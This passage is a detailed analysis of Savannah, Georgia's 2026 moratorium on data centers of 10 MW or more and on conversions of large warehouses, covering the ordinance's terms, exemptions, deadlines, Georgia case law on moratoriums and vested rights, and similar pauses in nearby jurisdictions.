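The council was right that cooling equipment makes noise around the clock. It gave no decibel figures, and the noise that reaches a neighbor depends on the machines, the distance and any obstacles in between. The council was also right to mention low-frequency sound separately, because cities often set noise limits on a scale that gives low-pitched sound less weight, and walls block it less well than high-pitched sound. A data center could therefore comply with an ordinary noise limit and still keep people awake.

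Replacing evaporative cooling with air-cooled equipment saves water but usually requires more fans and more electricity. If Savannah sets a strict water limit without an equally careful noise limit, it could encourage louder data centers.

The council found that backup diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The generators run mainly during tests and power failures, so they usually emit far less in a year than they could. The worst case for neighbors would be a long outage, such as one after a hurricane, when every generator at a site might run for days.

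The council also cited the effect of waste heat on city temperatures. This is a minor concern at the 10 MW threshold, since midday sun delivers about the same energy to two and a half acres. A campus of several hundred megawatts would be a greater concern for its immediate surroundings.

The finding on traffic concerns construction trucks, which burden nearby streets until the building opens. After that, a data center with a few dozen employees brings very few trucks, while a warehouse brings them every day, so Savannah might prefer the data center if traffic were the only consideration.

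### The arguments for and against a pause

The best argument for Savannah's pause is timing. If a developer files a valid application under weak rules, the city may have to process it under those rules, even if it adopts a stricter ordinance a month later. Waiting did little harm because no one had applied to build a large data center. This argument holds even though the council overstated the water use of the smaller projects the pause covered.

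One Hundred Miles, the coastal conservation group, was already making a similar case before OpenAI's announcement. In December 2025, when neighboring Port Wentworth was considering zoning for data centers, a flyer from the group listed five Georgia counties that had paused data centers and four that had added requirements for them, according to The Current's *Port Wentworth panel advises against data centers* (2025). Port Wentworth adopted the zoning that month over the objections of residents who wanted a moratorium, according to The Current's *The Tide* (2026). Before the Savannah vote, Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles told Van Brimmer that data centers wanting to be good neighbors should accept the local rules, "even if that means staying out."

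No business group in Savannah appears to have publicly opposed the moratorium. On 31 August, four days after the vote, however, President Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor." He promised lower taxes and plentiful jobs to places that accept them. The tax argument has some force, given what OpenAI is due to pay in Effingham. The jobs argument is weaker because most data centers employ few people once they open, though unions tend to welcome the construction work.

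When Birmingham considered its pause in January, industry supporters made a more careful objection, warning against singling out one industry for regulations that may be unnecessary, Bloomberg Government reported. In Savannah they could point out that a large paper mill typically uses millions of gallons of water a day, many times more than a 10 MW data center. A general limit on water or noise would treat every industrial user alike. Savannah could still choose that approach when the pause ends, and the objection is more useful for designing the permanent rules than as a reason to have skipped the pause.

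### The city's study since August

The ordinance requires city staff to assess during the pause whether water, sewer, drainage, electrical and road systems can support large data centers, and to estimate their effects on jobs, tax revenue, property values and quality of life. Staff must also propose zoning categories, site standards such as setbacks and noise limits, rules for converting warehouses, and any needed changes to the city's comprehensive plan.

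City staff have 155 days to do the study, which is a short time for this much work. The agenda entry put the measure's financial impact at $0, so the council does not seem to have set aside money for outside engineers. In *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends pauses of at least 180 days so that residents have a meaningful chance to take part. Savannah's pause is 25 days shorter than that, unless the council extends it.

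By 5 December, 100 days after the vote, the city did not appear to have published any study results or draft zoning rules, scheduled a hearing on permanent rules, or moved to extend the pause. Staff may have made progress that is not yet public.

If Johnson signed the ordinance on the day of the vote, the moratorium expires at the end of January 2027. To have permanent rules in place by then, the city would have to advertise a hearing by about the middle of that month. Otherwise, the council can extend the moratorium once, by up to 60 days, if it finds that the study is unfinished and the moratorium is still necessary, which would give staff until late March.

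## What the Savannah ordinance forbids and allows

Savannah's moratorium contains two rules, and a project has to wait if either applies. Under the 10 MW rule, city staff must refuse applications for new or expanded data centers with a design load of 10 MW or more. Under the conversion rule, they must refuse applications to put a data center in an existing warehouse or industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet, apparently even if the data center would need very little power. Van Brimmer's preview of the vote gave both thresholds in one sentence, so a reader could easily think the moratorium applies only to projects that meet both.

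The City of Savannah attached an unsigned, undated copy of the ordinance to the council's agenda. A signed copy does not appear to be online. After the vote, The Current GA (2026) reported the same 155-day length and the same two thresholds, so the council evidently kept the main terms. It could have amended details such as the exemptions and deadlines, but the news coverage mentions no amendment.

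Here is how the text would apply to four hypothetical projects:

| Project | Likely result during the pause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New 9 MW data center | Staff can process it | Its load is below 10 MW |
| Two new 6 MW data centers, 800 feet apart | Staff must refuse both | The city adds their loads, for a total of 12 MW |
| 4 MW data center in a 250,000-square-foot warehouse | Staff will probably refuse it | The conversion rule covers it, but an exemption conflicts with that rule |
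| Data center of less than 25,000 square feet | Staff can usually process it | Its load is probably below 10 MW, but its location matters |

### The 10 MW rule

The ordinance covers facilities whose main purpose is to house computers and networking equipment that store, process or distribute data. It would not cover a hospital with a server room or a warehouse with a few racks of computers for tracking its own cargo.

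Staff can take a data center's design load from its design documents, its engineering specifications or the developer's application for electric service. The definition of a data center includes the cooling and power equipment, so the 10 MW threshold applies to the whole facility. Developers often quote only the power that goes to the computers, and cooling and electrical losses commonly add 20% to 50% to that figure. If they add 30%, a data center whose computers use 9 MW would need 11.7 MW in total and would have to wait.

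The rule does not cover a new data center that needs 9 MW in total. Staff can process the application under the existing zoning code, and the developer might get its permits before the city adopts any limits on noise or water use for data centers.

The 10 MW rule also covers expanding an existing facility to 10 MW or more. A 6 MW data center could grow to 9 MW during the pause but not to 12 MW. The wording is less clear about expanding a facility that is already above the threshold, say from 12 MW to 20 MW, but the council presumably meant to stop that too.

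### The conversion rule

The conversion rule applies to existing buildings, occupied or empty, with a floor area of at least 200,000 square feet. The building must originally or most recently have been a warehouse, factory or similar industrial building. Connected buildings on the same property count as one, so the rule would cover two linked warehouses of 110,000 square feet each.

The conversion rule would not cover an old shopping mall of the same size or a new building on the site of a demolished factory, although the 10 MW rule could still apply to either. For example, if a developer cleared part of the closed International Paper mill and built a data center there, only the 10 MW rule could apply.

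The conversion rule also covers partial conversions. An operator who wanted to lease 10,000 square feet of a 250,000-square-foot warehouse for servers would have to wait. That could affect the small operators that had looked at empty buildings in the city.

The ordinance is contradictory about the 4 MW data center in a 250,000-square-foot warehouse. It defines a conversion as any such project "regardless of the Electrical Capacity of the proposed Data Center", and its section on scope repeats this. But that section also exempts data centers of less than 10 MW, with no exception for those in large warehouses. Staff would have to refuse the application under the conversion provision but could process it under the exemption.

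The city has the better argument for refusing a conversion under 10 MW. If the exemption for data centers under 10 MW covered conversions, the conversion rule would do almost nothing, because the 10 MW rule is meant to cover the larger ones. Courts generally avoid readings that make a provision pointless. Another exemption protects data centers already operating in large warehouses, but only if they do not seek more floor area or power. The council would have had little reason to add that condition if every data center under 10 MW were already exempt. The city's own summary for the council also described the ban on large conversions as having no minimum load.

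The warehouse owner would still have a real case. The ordinance plainly exempts data centers under 10 MW, without qualification, and Georgia courts tend to resolve ambiguities in zoning restrictions in the owner's favor. A separate clause preserves the city's power to process applications for "uses other than Large-Scale Data Centers, or Conversion Activity". The council probably meant to exclude both from that power, but because of the comma, an owner could argue that the city may process conversions. The council could settle the matter by limiting the 10 MW exemption to data centers outside large warehouses.

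The ordinance may also leave a gap for conversions of buildings just below the size limit. A 150,000-square-foot warehouse is too small for the conversion rule, but it could hold about 120 MW of equipment at the power density of OpenAI's Effingham campus. The 10 MW rule covers the "construction" of a new data center or the "expansion" of an existing facility, and the ordinance treats both as distinct from conversion. A developer could argue that refitting an old warehouse is neither. This argument would probably fail, because installing 120 MW of equipment amounts to constructing a data center in any ordinary sense, and the section on scope mentions conversions for large-scale data centers. Still, it is odd that the ordinance leaves such a large conversion open to interpretation, since the council was particularly worried about conversions.

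### When separate data centers count as one

A developer could easily avoid a threshold that applied to each building separately. It could divide a 30 MW campus into four data centers of 7.5 MW each, for example. The ordinance therefore adds the loads of two or more data centers if they have any one of these links:

- Their parcels are within 1,000 feet of each other, measured between the nearest property boundaries.
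- They share infrastructure, such as a substation, cooling system, fiber-optic connection or backup generators.
- They are under common ownership or control.

Two 6 MW data centers 800 feet apart meet the distance test, so the city would treat them as a single 12 MW data center, even if their owners were unrelated. If one were already operating, it could presumably continue, because the moratorium restricts new applications, but the second would have to wait. The city measures from the property lines, so two data centers on large adjoining parcels would count together even if their buildings were half a mile apart.

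The ordinance treats two companies as under common control if one holds at least 25% of the other's voting rights or equity, or if the same parent holds at least 25% of each. An investor with 30% of two otherwise unrelated developers could therefore link their projects. Companies are also linked if the same people manage them or if they have a joint venture or similar agreement to develop, own or operate data centers. Neither of these links requires a minimum stake, so a firm hired to run data centers for several owners could link them all.

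The three tests are so broad that they could produce strange results. One utility substation can serve thousands of customers, so two small data centers on opposite sides of a neighborhood might share one without any other connection. The ownership test has no distance limit, so read literally, it would let the city add a company's data centers in Atlanta to a 2 MW facility the company wanted to build in Savannah. City staff would probably count only data centers in Savannah, since the ordinance applies only there, but the definition does not include that limit.

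A later section of the ordinance takes a more flexible approach. It directs City Manager Joseph Melder, or someone he designates, to consider five factors when deciding whether several projects are really one:

1. whether they have common ownership or control
2. whether they are within 1,000 feet of each other
3. whether they share infrastructure, utilities, access or operating systems
4. whether the developers planned, marketed or financed them together
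5. whether their combined load would reach 10 MW

This section does not specify the weight of each factor. Two unrelated 6 MW data centers 800 feet apart would meet only the distance and combined-load factors, and the city manager might reasonably conclude that they were separate projects. But under the definition of a large-scale data center, the city must add their loads together solely because they are that close. The definition probably prevails because it is mandatory, while the city manager only has to consider the listed factors. An applicant whose loads were combined this way would have good reason to appeal.

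### Projects arranged to avoid the limits

The ordinance also makes it a violation to divide, phase or otherwise arrange a data center project to avoid its limits. It sets no fine of its own. In practice, the city treats the pieces as one project and refuses the applications.

A developer who deliberately chose 9 MW to stay below the threshold would not violate this rule if that were the whole project, because the total would still be 9 MW. The developer would have a problem if the 9 MW were the first phase of something larger. A request to Georgia Power for 30 MW of service would be strong evidence of that, as would a brochure advertising a second building.

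This rule will be hard to enforce against a developer willing to wait. The moratorium is temporary, so a company could build 9 MW now and apply to expand after it ends. Without a record of the company's plans, the city would struggle to prove that the company had intended to expand from the start.

### What staff must refuse or hold

During the pause, no city department or employee may accept, process or approve an application that either rule covers. This applies to rezonings, variances (permission to depart from a zoning standard), special-use and conditional-use permits, building permits, site plans and permits to disturb land. It also applies to grading permits for new construction and change-of-occupancy permits for conversions. The moratorium applies in every zoning district in the city.

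During the moratorium, developers can still buy land, design buildings and negotiate with Georgia Power, because none of that requires an application to the city. Georgia Power can also build substations and power lines, since the ordinance excludes the utility's own work. A developer could therefore have a complete application ready for the first day after the moratorium ends. If it would have spent the winter on design work anyway, the moratorium might delay it very little.

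An owner could also request an industrial rezoning without mentioning a data center. Staff would have no obvious reason to refuse unless they found evidence of the owner's plans. The rezoning could outlast the moratorium, and the owner might later be able to build a data center under whatever rules the city adopted for that district.

Staff must hold any covered application that was already pending when the moratorium took effect. They cannot reject it because of the pause, and the applicant keeps the original filing date. That date could matter because an applicant may be able to claim the right to be reviewed under the rules in effect when it filed. The ordinance does not settle whether the city will judge held applications under the old code or the new rules. Staff cannot accept new covered applications during the pause, so those applicants get no filing date.

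### Exemptions and the small data center

Besides data centers under 10 MW, the ordinance exempts:

- existing data centers below 10 MW, unless they seek to expand to 10 MW or more
- maintenance, repairs, interior changes and equipment replacement that do not raise an existing data center's load to 10 MW or more
- telecommunications facilities that Georgia regulates under its Telecommunications and Competition Development Act
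- data centers already operating in large warehouses, if they seek no additional floor area or power
- conversions of large warehouses to any other use

The exemption for replacing equipment matters because newer computers often use more power in the same space. The owner of a small data center can replace its servers and increase its load to just under 10 MW without adding floor space. The exemption for operations in large warehouses does not allow any increase in load.

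The ordinance has no exemption based on the size of the data center itself, but most small ones draw well under 10 MW. At 150 watts per square foot, for example, a 25,000-square-foot facility would draw 3.75 MW. Staff could process an application for it if it were in its own building, but the conversion rule would probably block it if the operator wanted to use part of a large warehouse.

Two small projects are already in the city's permit process. The moratorium should not affect them if both are below 10 MW and outside large warehouses, unless one of the links between data centers brings their combined load to 10 MW. The Current GA's report does not give either project's load or location.

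### The five tests for an exception

A developer whose project is not exempt can ask the city manager for an exception. It must prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test in most civil lawsuits. A project for new construction has to pass the first four of these tests, and a conversion has to pass all five:

1. The developer has signed binding commitments, with financial guarantees, to pay for improvements that fully offset the project's effects on water, sewers, drainage, electricity and roads.
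2. The project complies with the city's existing noise, environmental and land-use rules.
3. Refusing the exception would leave the property with no economically viable use, so that the refusal would amount to a regulatory taking. This is a restriction so severe that the law treats it as taking the property.
4. The exception would not harm public health, safety or welfare.
5. For a conversion, a licensed engineer has certified that the building and site can support a data center without harming neighboring properties.

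Almost no one could pass the third test. The owner of an empty warehouse can still rent it to an importer, and the owner of vacant industrial land can usually build something else on it. Owners can also try again after the five-month pause. The council found in the ordinance that owners keep all economically viable uses of their property during the moratorium. To grant an exception, the city manager would have to conclude that this finding was wrong for that owner's property.

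The infrastructure test is also hard to meet because the developer must show that its improvements would fully offset the project's effects, while the city is still studying how much capacity it has. The developer would also have to make expensive commitments before knowing whether it would get the exception. The public-welfare test is vague, although the council described all the criteria as objective.

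The exception therefore seems more useful to the city as a legal safeguard than to developers as a way to get projects approved. It lets an owner facing extreme hardship seek relief from the city before suing. A project would not qualify just because it had excellent noise controls and its own water supply, since the owner would also have to show that the land was useless for anything else.

### Projects already under way

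The ordinance also protects some owners who committed to a project before the moratorium took effect. It recognizes a vested right, which is a legal claim to finish a project under the earlier rules, in three situations. Each requires substantial spending in good faith before the moratorium began.

For new construction, the city must already have issued a building permit for a large-scale data center. For a conversion, it must have issued a building permit or a change-of-occupancy permit. The owner or operator of an occupied warehouse can also qualify without a permit if it had signed a binding contract to convert the building, a development agreement, or an agreement to end a tenant's lease. It must also have relied on the zoning rules that applied at the time.

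The option for occupied warehouses seems meant for an owner who has already given up a paying tenant to make room for a data center. An owner who signed the same conversion contract for an empty warehouse would not qualify without a permit, even if the owner had spent as much. Elsewhere in the ordinance, the council treated occupied and empty buildings alike.

To count as substantial under the ordinance, spending must be "material" relative to the project's total cost and depend directly on the permit or contract. The ordinance does not set a dollar amount or percentage. Site preparation, foundations, utility work and custom-made materials all count. Spending $2 million would probably be enough for a $10 million server facility, but it would be only 0.2% of the cost of a $1 billion campus.

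Owners had 30 calendar days from the effective date to file a written claim with supporting documents. If Mayor Van Johnson signed the ordinance on the day of the vote, the deadline was 26 September 2026, a Saturday. Anyone who missed it gave up the claim, at least under the ordinance. The city manager had 15 business days after receiving a complete claim to issue a written decision with findings of fact. There may have been few claims for new construction, since no one had applied to build a large data center before the vote.

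### Appeals

An applicant can appeal to the mayor and aldermen if the city manager decides that several projects count as one or refuses an exception. The applicant must file a notice with the city clerk within 30 calendar days of the written decision. The council must then hear the appeal at a public meeting within 45 days.

These deadlines are long for such a short moratorium. If the city manager refused an exception on 4 January 2027 and the developer appealed the same day, the council could wait until 18 February to hear the case, three weeks after the moratorium would end without an extension. The ordinance also sets no deadline for the city manager to decide on an exception.

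The ordinance doesn't let owners appeal decisions on vested rights to the council, which is surprising because an owner with a half-built project has more to lose than one who has only applied for an exception. The owner would presumably have to go to court. The ordinance also has no special appeal for applicants whose papers staff refuse to accept. The owner of the 4 MW warehouse project, for example, might have to use the city's ordinary zoning appeals process or sue to get a ruling on the conflicting provisions.

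### When the moratorium ends

The moratorium took effect when the council had adopted it and the mayor had signed it. The ordinance counts 155 calendar days beginning on that date. The following dates assume that Johnson signed it on 27 August and count that day as day 1:

| Event | Day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium takes effect | 1 | 27 August 2026 |
| Last day without an extension | 155 | 28 January 2027 |
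| Last day with the longest possible extension | 215 | 29 March 2027 |

If Johnson signed later, the last two dates would be later by the same number of days. Direct Message News' *Savannah, Georgia just froze new data-center development at 10 megawatts or more* (2026) also says the moratorium ends in late January.

The moratorium expires automatically, but the council may extend it once. To do so, it must pass a separate ordinance under the state's zoning procedures, with public notice and a hearing, and find that the study is unfinished and the moratorium is still reasonably necessary. Its total length, including the extension, may not exceed 215 days.

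The council can use the extension only if it finds that the study is incomplete. If staff finished the study in mid-January but the council needed several more weeks to debate the permanent rules, it could not truthfully make that finding. It could still try to amend the ordinance or pass a new moratorium, so the 215-day limit is not necessarily final.

The schedule is also tight. The City of Savannah's August agenda lists meetings on 13 August, 27 August and 10 September, which are second and fourth Thursdays. If the council keeps to that pattern in January, it will meet on the 14th and on the 28th, the last day of the moratorium. The city must give 15 days' notice of a hearing, so it would have to advertise by 30 December for the first meeting or by 13 January for the second.

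### How a court order would stop the clock

If a court blocks all or part of the ordinance, the 155-day period pauses until the court's order ends, so a developer can't wait out the moratorium while the order is in effect. The city clerk must keep a public record of the interruption and the new expiration date.

If a judge blocked the moratorium for 40 days, from 1 December 2026 through 9 January 2027, the city would have used 96 days of the pause by the end of November and have 59 left. The moratorium would resume on 10 January and run until 9 March instead of 28 January.

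A court order temporarily blocking one part of the ordinance could make the rest last longer. If a warehouse owner persuaded a judge to block the conversion rule for 40 days, the countdown for the whole moratorium would pause. The 10 MW rule would remain in force during those 40 days, so a developer who wanted to build a new data center would wait 195 days instead of 155. If a court permanently struck down the conversion rule, the 10 MW rule would survive because the council provided that the remaining parts of the ordinance should stand.

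The ordinance does not specify how stopping the clock fits with the 215-day limit. In the example, adding a full 60-day extension to 9 March would carry the moratorium to 8 May. But the ordinance says the moratorium may "in no event" last more than 215 calendar days from the effective date, which would end it on 29 March. A court order lasting more than 60 days would create the same conflict even without an extension.

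The city could argue that the limit counts only the days when the moratorium is in force. That reading would explain why the clerk must calculate a new expiration date. A developer would answer that the limit runs "from the Effective Date" and allows no exceptions. The developer's reading is closer to the text. It would also protect people whose projects remained on hold throughout the court order.

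### The six subjects of the study

The required study covers infrastructure capacity, zoning categories, site standards, economic and community effects, changes to the city's comprehensive plan, and rules for conversions. The zoning options include an overlay district, which would add rules to an area's ordinary zoning. For conversions, staff must also consider structural strength, fire suppression and compatibility with neighbors.

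The council cited pollution from backup diesel generators and the effect of waste heat on city temperatures as reasons for the moratorium, but the list of required subjects includes neither. Staff can add them because the list is a minimum. Generator exhaust is worth studying because the city could reduce the harm to neighbors through ordinary site rules, such as larger setbacks and limits on when operators test their generators.

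The first five subjects also concern data centers of 10 MW or more, or the planning changes needed for them. Only the work on conversions clearly extends to smaller ones. If staff studied only the minimum, a new 9 MW data center could still lack a zoning category or noise standard of its own after the permanent rules took effect. Developers would then have a lasting reason to build just below the threshold.

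The ordinance does not require staff to publish the study or the council to adopt its recommendations.

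## Whether the Savannah moratorium would survive a court challenge

Savannah's moratorium would probably survive a lawsuit against the ordinance as a whole. Georgia's appellate courts have upheld two shorter moratoriums, and Savannah held a public hearing before adopting its own. A single owner might do better by proving that it already had a right to build, or by challenging the rules for exceptions. No one appears to have sued over the moratorium so far.

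### Where the power comes from

Georgia's constitution gives cities and counties the power to zone and lets the legislature set the procedures. The legislature's Zoning Procedures Law requires public notice and a hearing before a zoning decision. Cities also have home rule, the power to pass ordinances on local matters that state law does not cover.

The council invoked all three in its ordinance. It mistakenly cited the constitution's zoning paragraph as the source of home rule, but the error should not matter because it also cited the correct home rule statute. Neither the zoning paragraph nor that statute mentions moratoriums. The council relied on two court decisions for the power to pause applications.

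The first is *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001), decided by the Supreme Court of Georgia. After a judge struck down Roswell's sign ordinance in November 1999, the city stopped taking applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet until 1 January. A billboard company applied for four signs and argued that the moratorium was void because the city had not followed the notice rules. The court ruled for the city, reasoning that a brief pause while a city writes new rules is not a "final legislative action", so the Zoning Procedures Law does not require notice or a hearing for it.

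*Roswell* helps Savannah, but the justices stressed that Roswell's moratorium lasted about a month and responded to a court order. Savannah's moratorium is five times as long, and no court had struck down the city's zoning code. Even in *Roswell*, one justice dissented, arguing that the moratorium was final for an owner who lost the right to use the existing rules. Savannah has less need of the exemption from the hearing requirement because it held a hearing.

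The second decision, *Carson v. Brown*, is a closer match. The Georgia Court of Appeals upheld the moratorium in that case in 2023, though the council attributed the ruling to the Supreme Court of Georgia. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in the same dispute dealt only with vested rights.

E. Howard Carson bought land in Forsyth County in 2016 and planned to build houses on 9,000-square-foot lots. In August the county declared an emergency moratorium on lots that small. On 1 September it held an advertised hearing and extended the moratorium to 7 December. Carson applied for a permit six days after the hearing, and the county returned his application. The appeals court held that the September resolution was valid even if the August one was not, and that the county could not accept the application.

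Savannah also held a hearing, set an end date and said it needed time to write new rules. The main difference is that Savannah's pause could last seven months with an extension, while Forsyth County's was due to last about four in all. Carson did not argue that four months was too long, so the decision does not show how long a pause can legally last.

### Defective notice

A mistake in the public notice could void the entire moratorium. The council stated in the ordinance that its notice was proper, but a judge would check the published advertisement and its date.

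State rules also require the hearing to give supporters and opponents equal time, with at least ten minutes for each side, according to the Northwest Georgia Regional Commission's *Legal Foundations of Planning and Zoning in GA* (2017). Savannah asked speakers to keep to two minutes each, which complies with the rule as long as each side could use several speakers to fill its ten minutes.

A procedural mistake can invalidate an entire zoning ordinance. *Zoning Cases*, a review of Georgia precedents, describes a county that lost its ordinance because it had not first properly adopted hearing procedures. A landowner was then entitled to a court order approving the proposed use. If Savannah's moratorium were void, the existing zoning code would presumably apply, and a developer could demand that the city process its application under it.

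Savannah could argue that, under *Roswell*, it did not have to give notice, although a court might not extend that decision to a five-month pause. It could also hold a properly advertised hearing and adopt the moratorium again, as *Carson* allows. Any developer that had applied in the meantime might still have a right to review under the old code.

Opponents of data centers use the same procedural rules. Residents challenging Effingham's data center zoning accuse the county of skipping a required hearing, according to The Current (2026). Jones County residents are challenging a data center ordinance adopted in January 2026 and call its hearings "shams", according to 41NBC's *Jones County residents file lawsuit challenging M-2 data center ordinance* (2026).

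### Whether the restriction is reasonable

The council said that the moratorium was reasonably necessary to protect the public and that its evidence met the standard in *DeKalb County v. Townsend Associates*. A judge would probably start with a newer case the council also cited, the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Diversified Holdings, LLP v. City of Suwanee* (2017).

Under *Diversified*, courts presume that a zoning restriction is valid. To overturn it, an owner must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it causes the owner significant harm and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morality or welfare. Courts consider how much value the land has lost, what the public gains, how suitable the land is for the uses the zoning allows, and how long it has been vacant.

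That test is hard to meet. The owner in *Diversified* had spent 26 years trying to sell land that Suwanee had zoned for commercial use. The land was worth at most $1.5 million under that zoning and about $5.9 million if the city allowed apartments. The owner still lost because the commercial zoning fit the surrounding area and the city's long-term plan.

A data center developer would have to show serious harm from a delay of five to seven months. The developer could challenge the council's thin evidence, particularly the exaggerated claim about water use. But Georgia courts have accepted environmental effects, traffic and long-range planning as reasons to restrict land use, so the city could defend the moratorium without the water claim.

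The conversion rule is harder to defend because it has no minimum load. A 1 MW data center in a corner of a large warehouse would put little strain on the water system or the grid. The city's best defense is that it wants to keep industrial buildings available for other employers, a goal that does not depend on how much power a data center uses.

### Vested rights

The ordinance protects fewer owners than state law does. In *Carson*, the appeals court listed four things an owner can rely on to gain a vested right despite a change in zoning:

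- a building permit or other permit that the government has issued
- the law in force when the owner properly filed a permit application
- development plans that officials have approved, formally or informally
- official assurances that a building permit will probably follow

For new construction, Savannah's clause recognizes only a building permit, not approved plans or official assurances. The ordinance does not rule out applying the city's new rules to an application filed before the moratorium. If the city did that, the developer would have a strong case.

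The ordinance's 30-day deadline for claims probably does not end these broader rights, because a city cannot cancel rights that the state constitution protects. If an owner missed the deadline but sued and won, the court would probably exempt that owner and leave the moratorium in place for everyone else.

Few owners are likely to qualify, and assurances are hard to prove. Before buying his land, Carson confirmed with the county's planning director that the zoning code allowed his lots. The Supreme Court held that this was not an assurance that he would get a permit.

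The Forsyth litigation did give developers one practical advantage. The courts held that returning an application because of a moratorium is not a decision on the application's merits, so Carson did not have to appeal within the county before asking a judge to order officials to process it. A warehouse owner whose application Savannah refuses to accept could make the same argument.

### Regulatory takings and the exception for total loss

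A developer could claim that the moratorium is a regulatory taking and demand compensation. Courts find a taking automatically if a regulation causes a permanent physical occupation of the property or leaves the owner with no economically beneficial use. In other cases they weigh the financial loss, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

In *Diversified*, the justices said they had found no zoning case in which an owner won compensation on this kind of claim. They also cited an earlier ruling that an owner had not suffered a taking while waiting for a rezoning decision.

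The U.S. Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Tahoe-Sierra* is even more useful to Savannah, although the council did not cite it. The justices held that moratoriums totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking. They suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoriums longer than a year, but Savannah's is limited to 215 days.

The exception process is easier to criticize. To get an exception, an owner must prove a total loss of economic use, which is already enough for a taking, and must also pass every other test. If an owner proved a total loss but could not afford to offset the project's effects on roads and sewers, the city manager would have to refuse the exception, even though the city might then owe compensation. An owner with a severe but partial loss could not get an exception either.

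The city could answer that it did not have to offer exceptions. The opinion in *Roswell* mentions no exceptions to that city's moratorium. Because the rest of Savannah's ordinance would probably survive, a developer who persuaded a court to strike down the exception rules might end up with a moratorium that had no exceptions.

### Vague standards

The council wrote detailed tests for exceptions because of the Supreme Court of Georgia's decision in *Davidson Mineral Properties, Inc. v. Monroe County* (1987). In 1985, Monroe County had adopted a "moratorium" that prohibited all commercial development unless the county commissioners gave permission. It had no end date and no criteria for granting permission. The commissioners had refused only one of 24 building permit applications before they turned down Davidson's rock quarry. The court found that the commissioners had uncontrolled discretion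 and let Davidson build.

The council used *Davidson* correctly, and its own ordinance is much more specific. The city manager must explain each decision on an exception with findings of fact. The public welfare test is the weakest. *Carson* describes an earlier case in which officials denied building permits based on general statements of purpose, and the Supreme Court ruled for the landowners. Savannah would be safer basing a refusal on one of the more concrete tests.

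A developer could also argue against any moratorium by quoting the court's broader statement in *Davidson* that the county could not block the quarry based on a zoning ordinance it had not yet adopted. But the justices expressly left open whether a county could impose a genuine temporary pause, and in *Roswell* they distinguished Monroe County's permission system from a temporary measure.

### Conflict with state utility regulation

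In 2002, the city of Buford imposed a one-year moratorium on new electric substations within 500 feet of residential property and ordered Georgia Power to stop building one. The Supreme Court of Georgia struck down the moratorium in *City of Buford v. Georgia Power Company* because state law leaves regulation of the utility's business to the Public Service Commission. The court had already rejected a county moratorium on high-voltage lines in *Rabun County v. Georgia Transmission Corporation* (2003).

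Savannah avoided Buford's mistake by restricting Georgia Power's customers and exempting the utility's substations and power lines. The moratorium's megawatt threshold does not change that, since a city can regulate a large industrial use without telling Georgia Power how to serve it.

The exception process is more open to challenge because it requires a developer to pay for improvements that fully offset its effects on electrical distribution. The city manager would have to judge whether changes to Georgia Power's network were adequate, and a developer could argue that this is the Public Service Commission's job. If a court agreed, it could remove that requirement and leave the rest of the moratorium in place.

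### Lawsuits over data center moratoriums

The main Georgia test of a data center moratorium is in DeKalb County. Shadowbox Studios sued the county for $30 million on 7 August 2026, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). The company wants to build a data center of more than 1 million square feet on 155 acres. There may be other, less publicized Georgia lawsuits.

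Shadowbox says county officials told it for three years that it could build. Its evidence includes an email from the planning department, which said the zoning code did not list data centers but the department would treat them as a communications use, allowed by right in two industrial districts. The county commissioners never approved that interpretation. A second company says planners made it similar promises, according to WSB-TV's *Another company says DeKalb leaders promised they could build a data center* (2026).

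The county refused Shadowbox's application in June because of the moratorium. In its appeal, Shadowbox Studios (2026) argued that it had gained vested rights before the moratorium, which it said began on 8 July 2025. Planning staff replied that their communications had created no such rights and that the argument was premature, according to DeKalb County (2026). The zoning appeals board scheduled a hearing for 9 September. 95.5 WSB's headline the next day, *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026), suggests that Shadowbox lost.

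The 2022 ruling against Carson weakens Shadowbox's case, because the email also describes what the zoning allowed and does not promise a permit. Shadowbox can argue that planners had to interpret a code that did not mention data centers, and that it spent millions of dollars relying on their interpretation. Savannah's code does not mention data centers either, so its staff should be careful about what they tell developers in writing.

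Savannah's moratorium is also easier to defend as temporary than DeKalb's. It is limited to 215 days, while another 100-day extension in June kept DeKalb's in place for more than a year.

Elsewhere, the results have varied:

- Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, following a developer's $100 million lawsuit, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Texas counties generally lack zoning power, so the case says little about Georgia.
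- A developer sued Chatham County, North Carolina, over a 12-month moratorium that blocked a 750 MW project, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). That county has no connection with Savannah's Chatham County.
- In October, a federal judge largely dismissed a challenge to Nashville's moratorium by the Atlanta company DC BLOX, as Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The judge found the company inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, but left it free to sue again.

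The moratorium's short length favors Savannah. It is due to end in January, while Carson's dispute lasted more than six years. A developer would need a quick court order to benefit from suing, and that order could also pause the count of days left in the moratorium.

### What the legislature could change

The Georgia General Assembly's *SB236*, introduced in the 2009–2010 session, would have added a chapter of general rules for local moratoriums to the state code. The two House bills that failed in 2026 would instead have imposed a statewide pause.

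The legislature could still limit how long a local moratorium may last or expressly authorize cities and counties to impose one. Such a law could settle the question of length, which *Carson* left open. The next session begins 17 days before Savannah's moratorium is due to expire, so a new law would be more likely to affect an extension or a later moratorium than the current one.

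## Garden City, Bloomingdale and Chatham County

Garden City, which borders Savannah to the northwest, paused data centers on 15 June 2026, more than ten weeks before Savannah did. Bloomingdale had a moratorium by late August, and the Chatham County commission adopted one for the unincorporated area on 11 September.

### Garden City acts before OpenAI's announcement

Garden City has almost 11,000 residents and the port's main container terminal. The Current GA reported that the mayor and all four council members present voted for a six-month moratorium. OpenAI announced its Effingham campus 37 days later. The company's talks with Effingham officials were still secret in June, so the project probably did not influence the vote.

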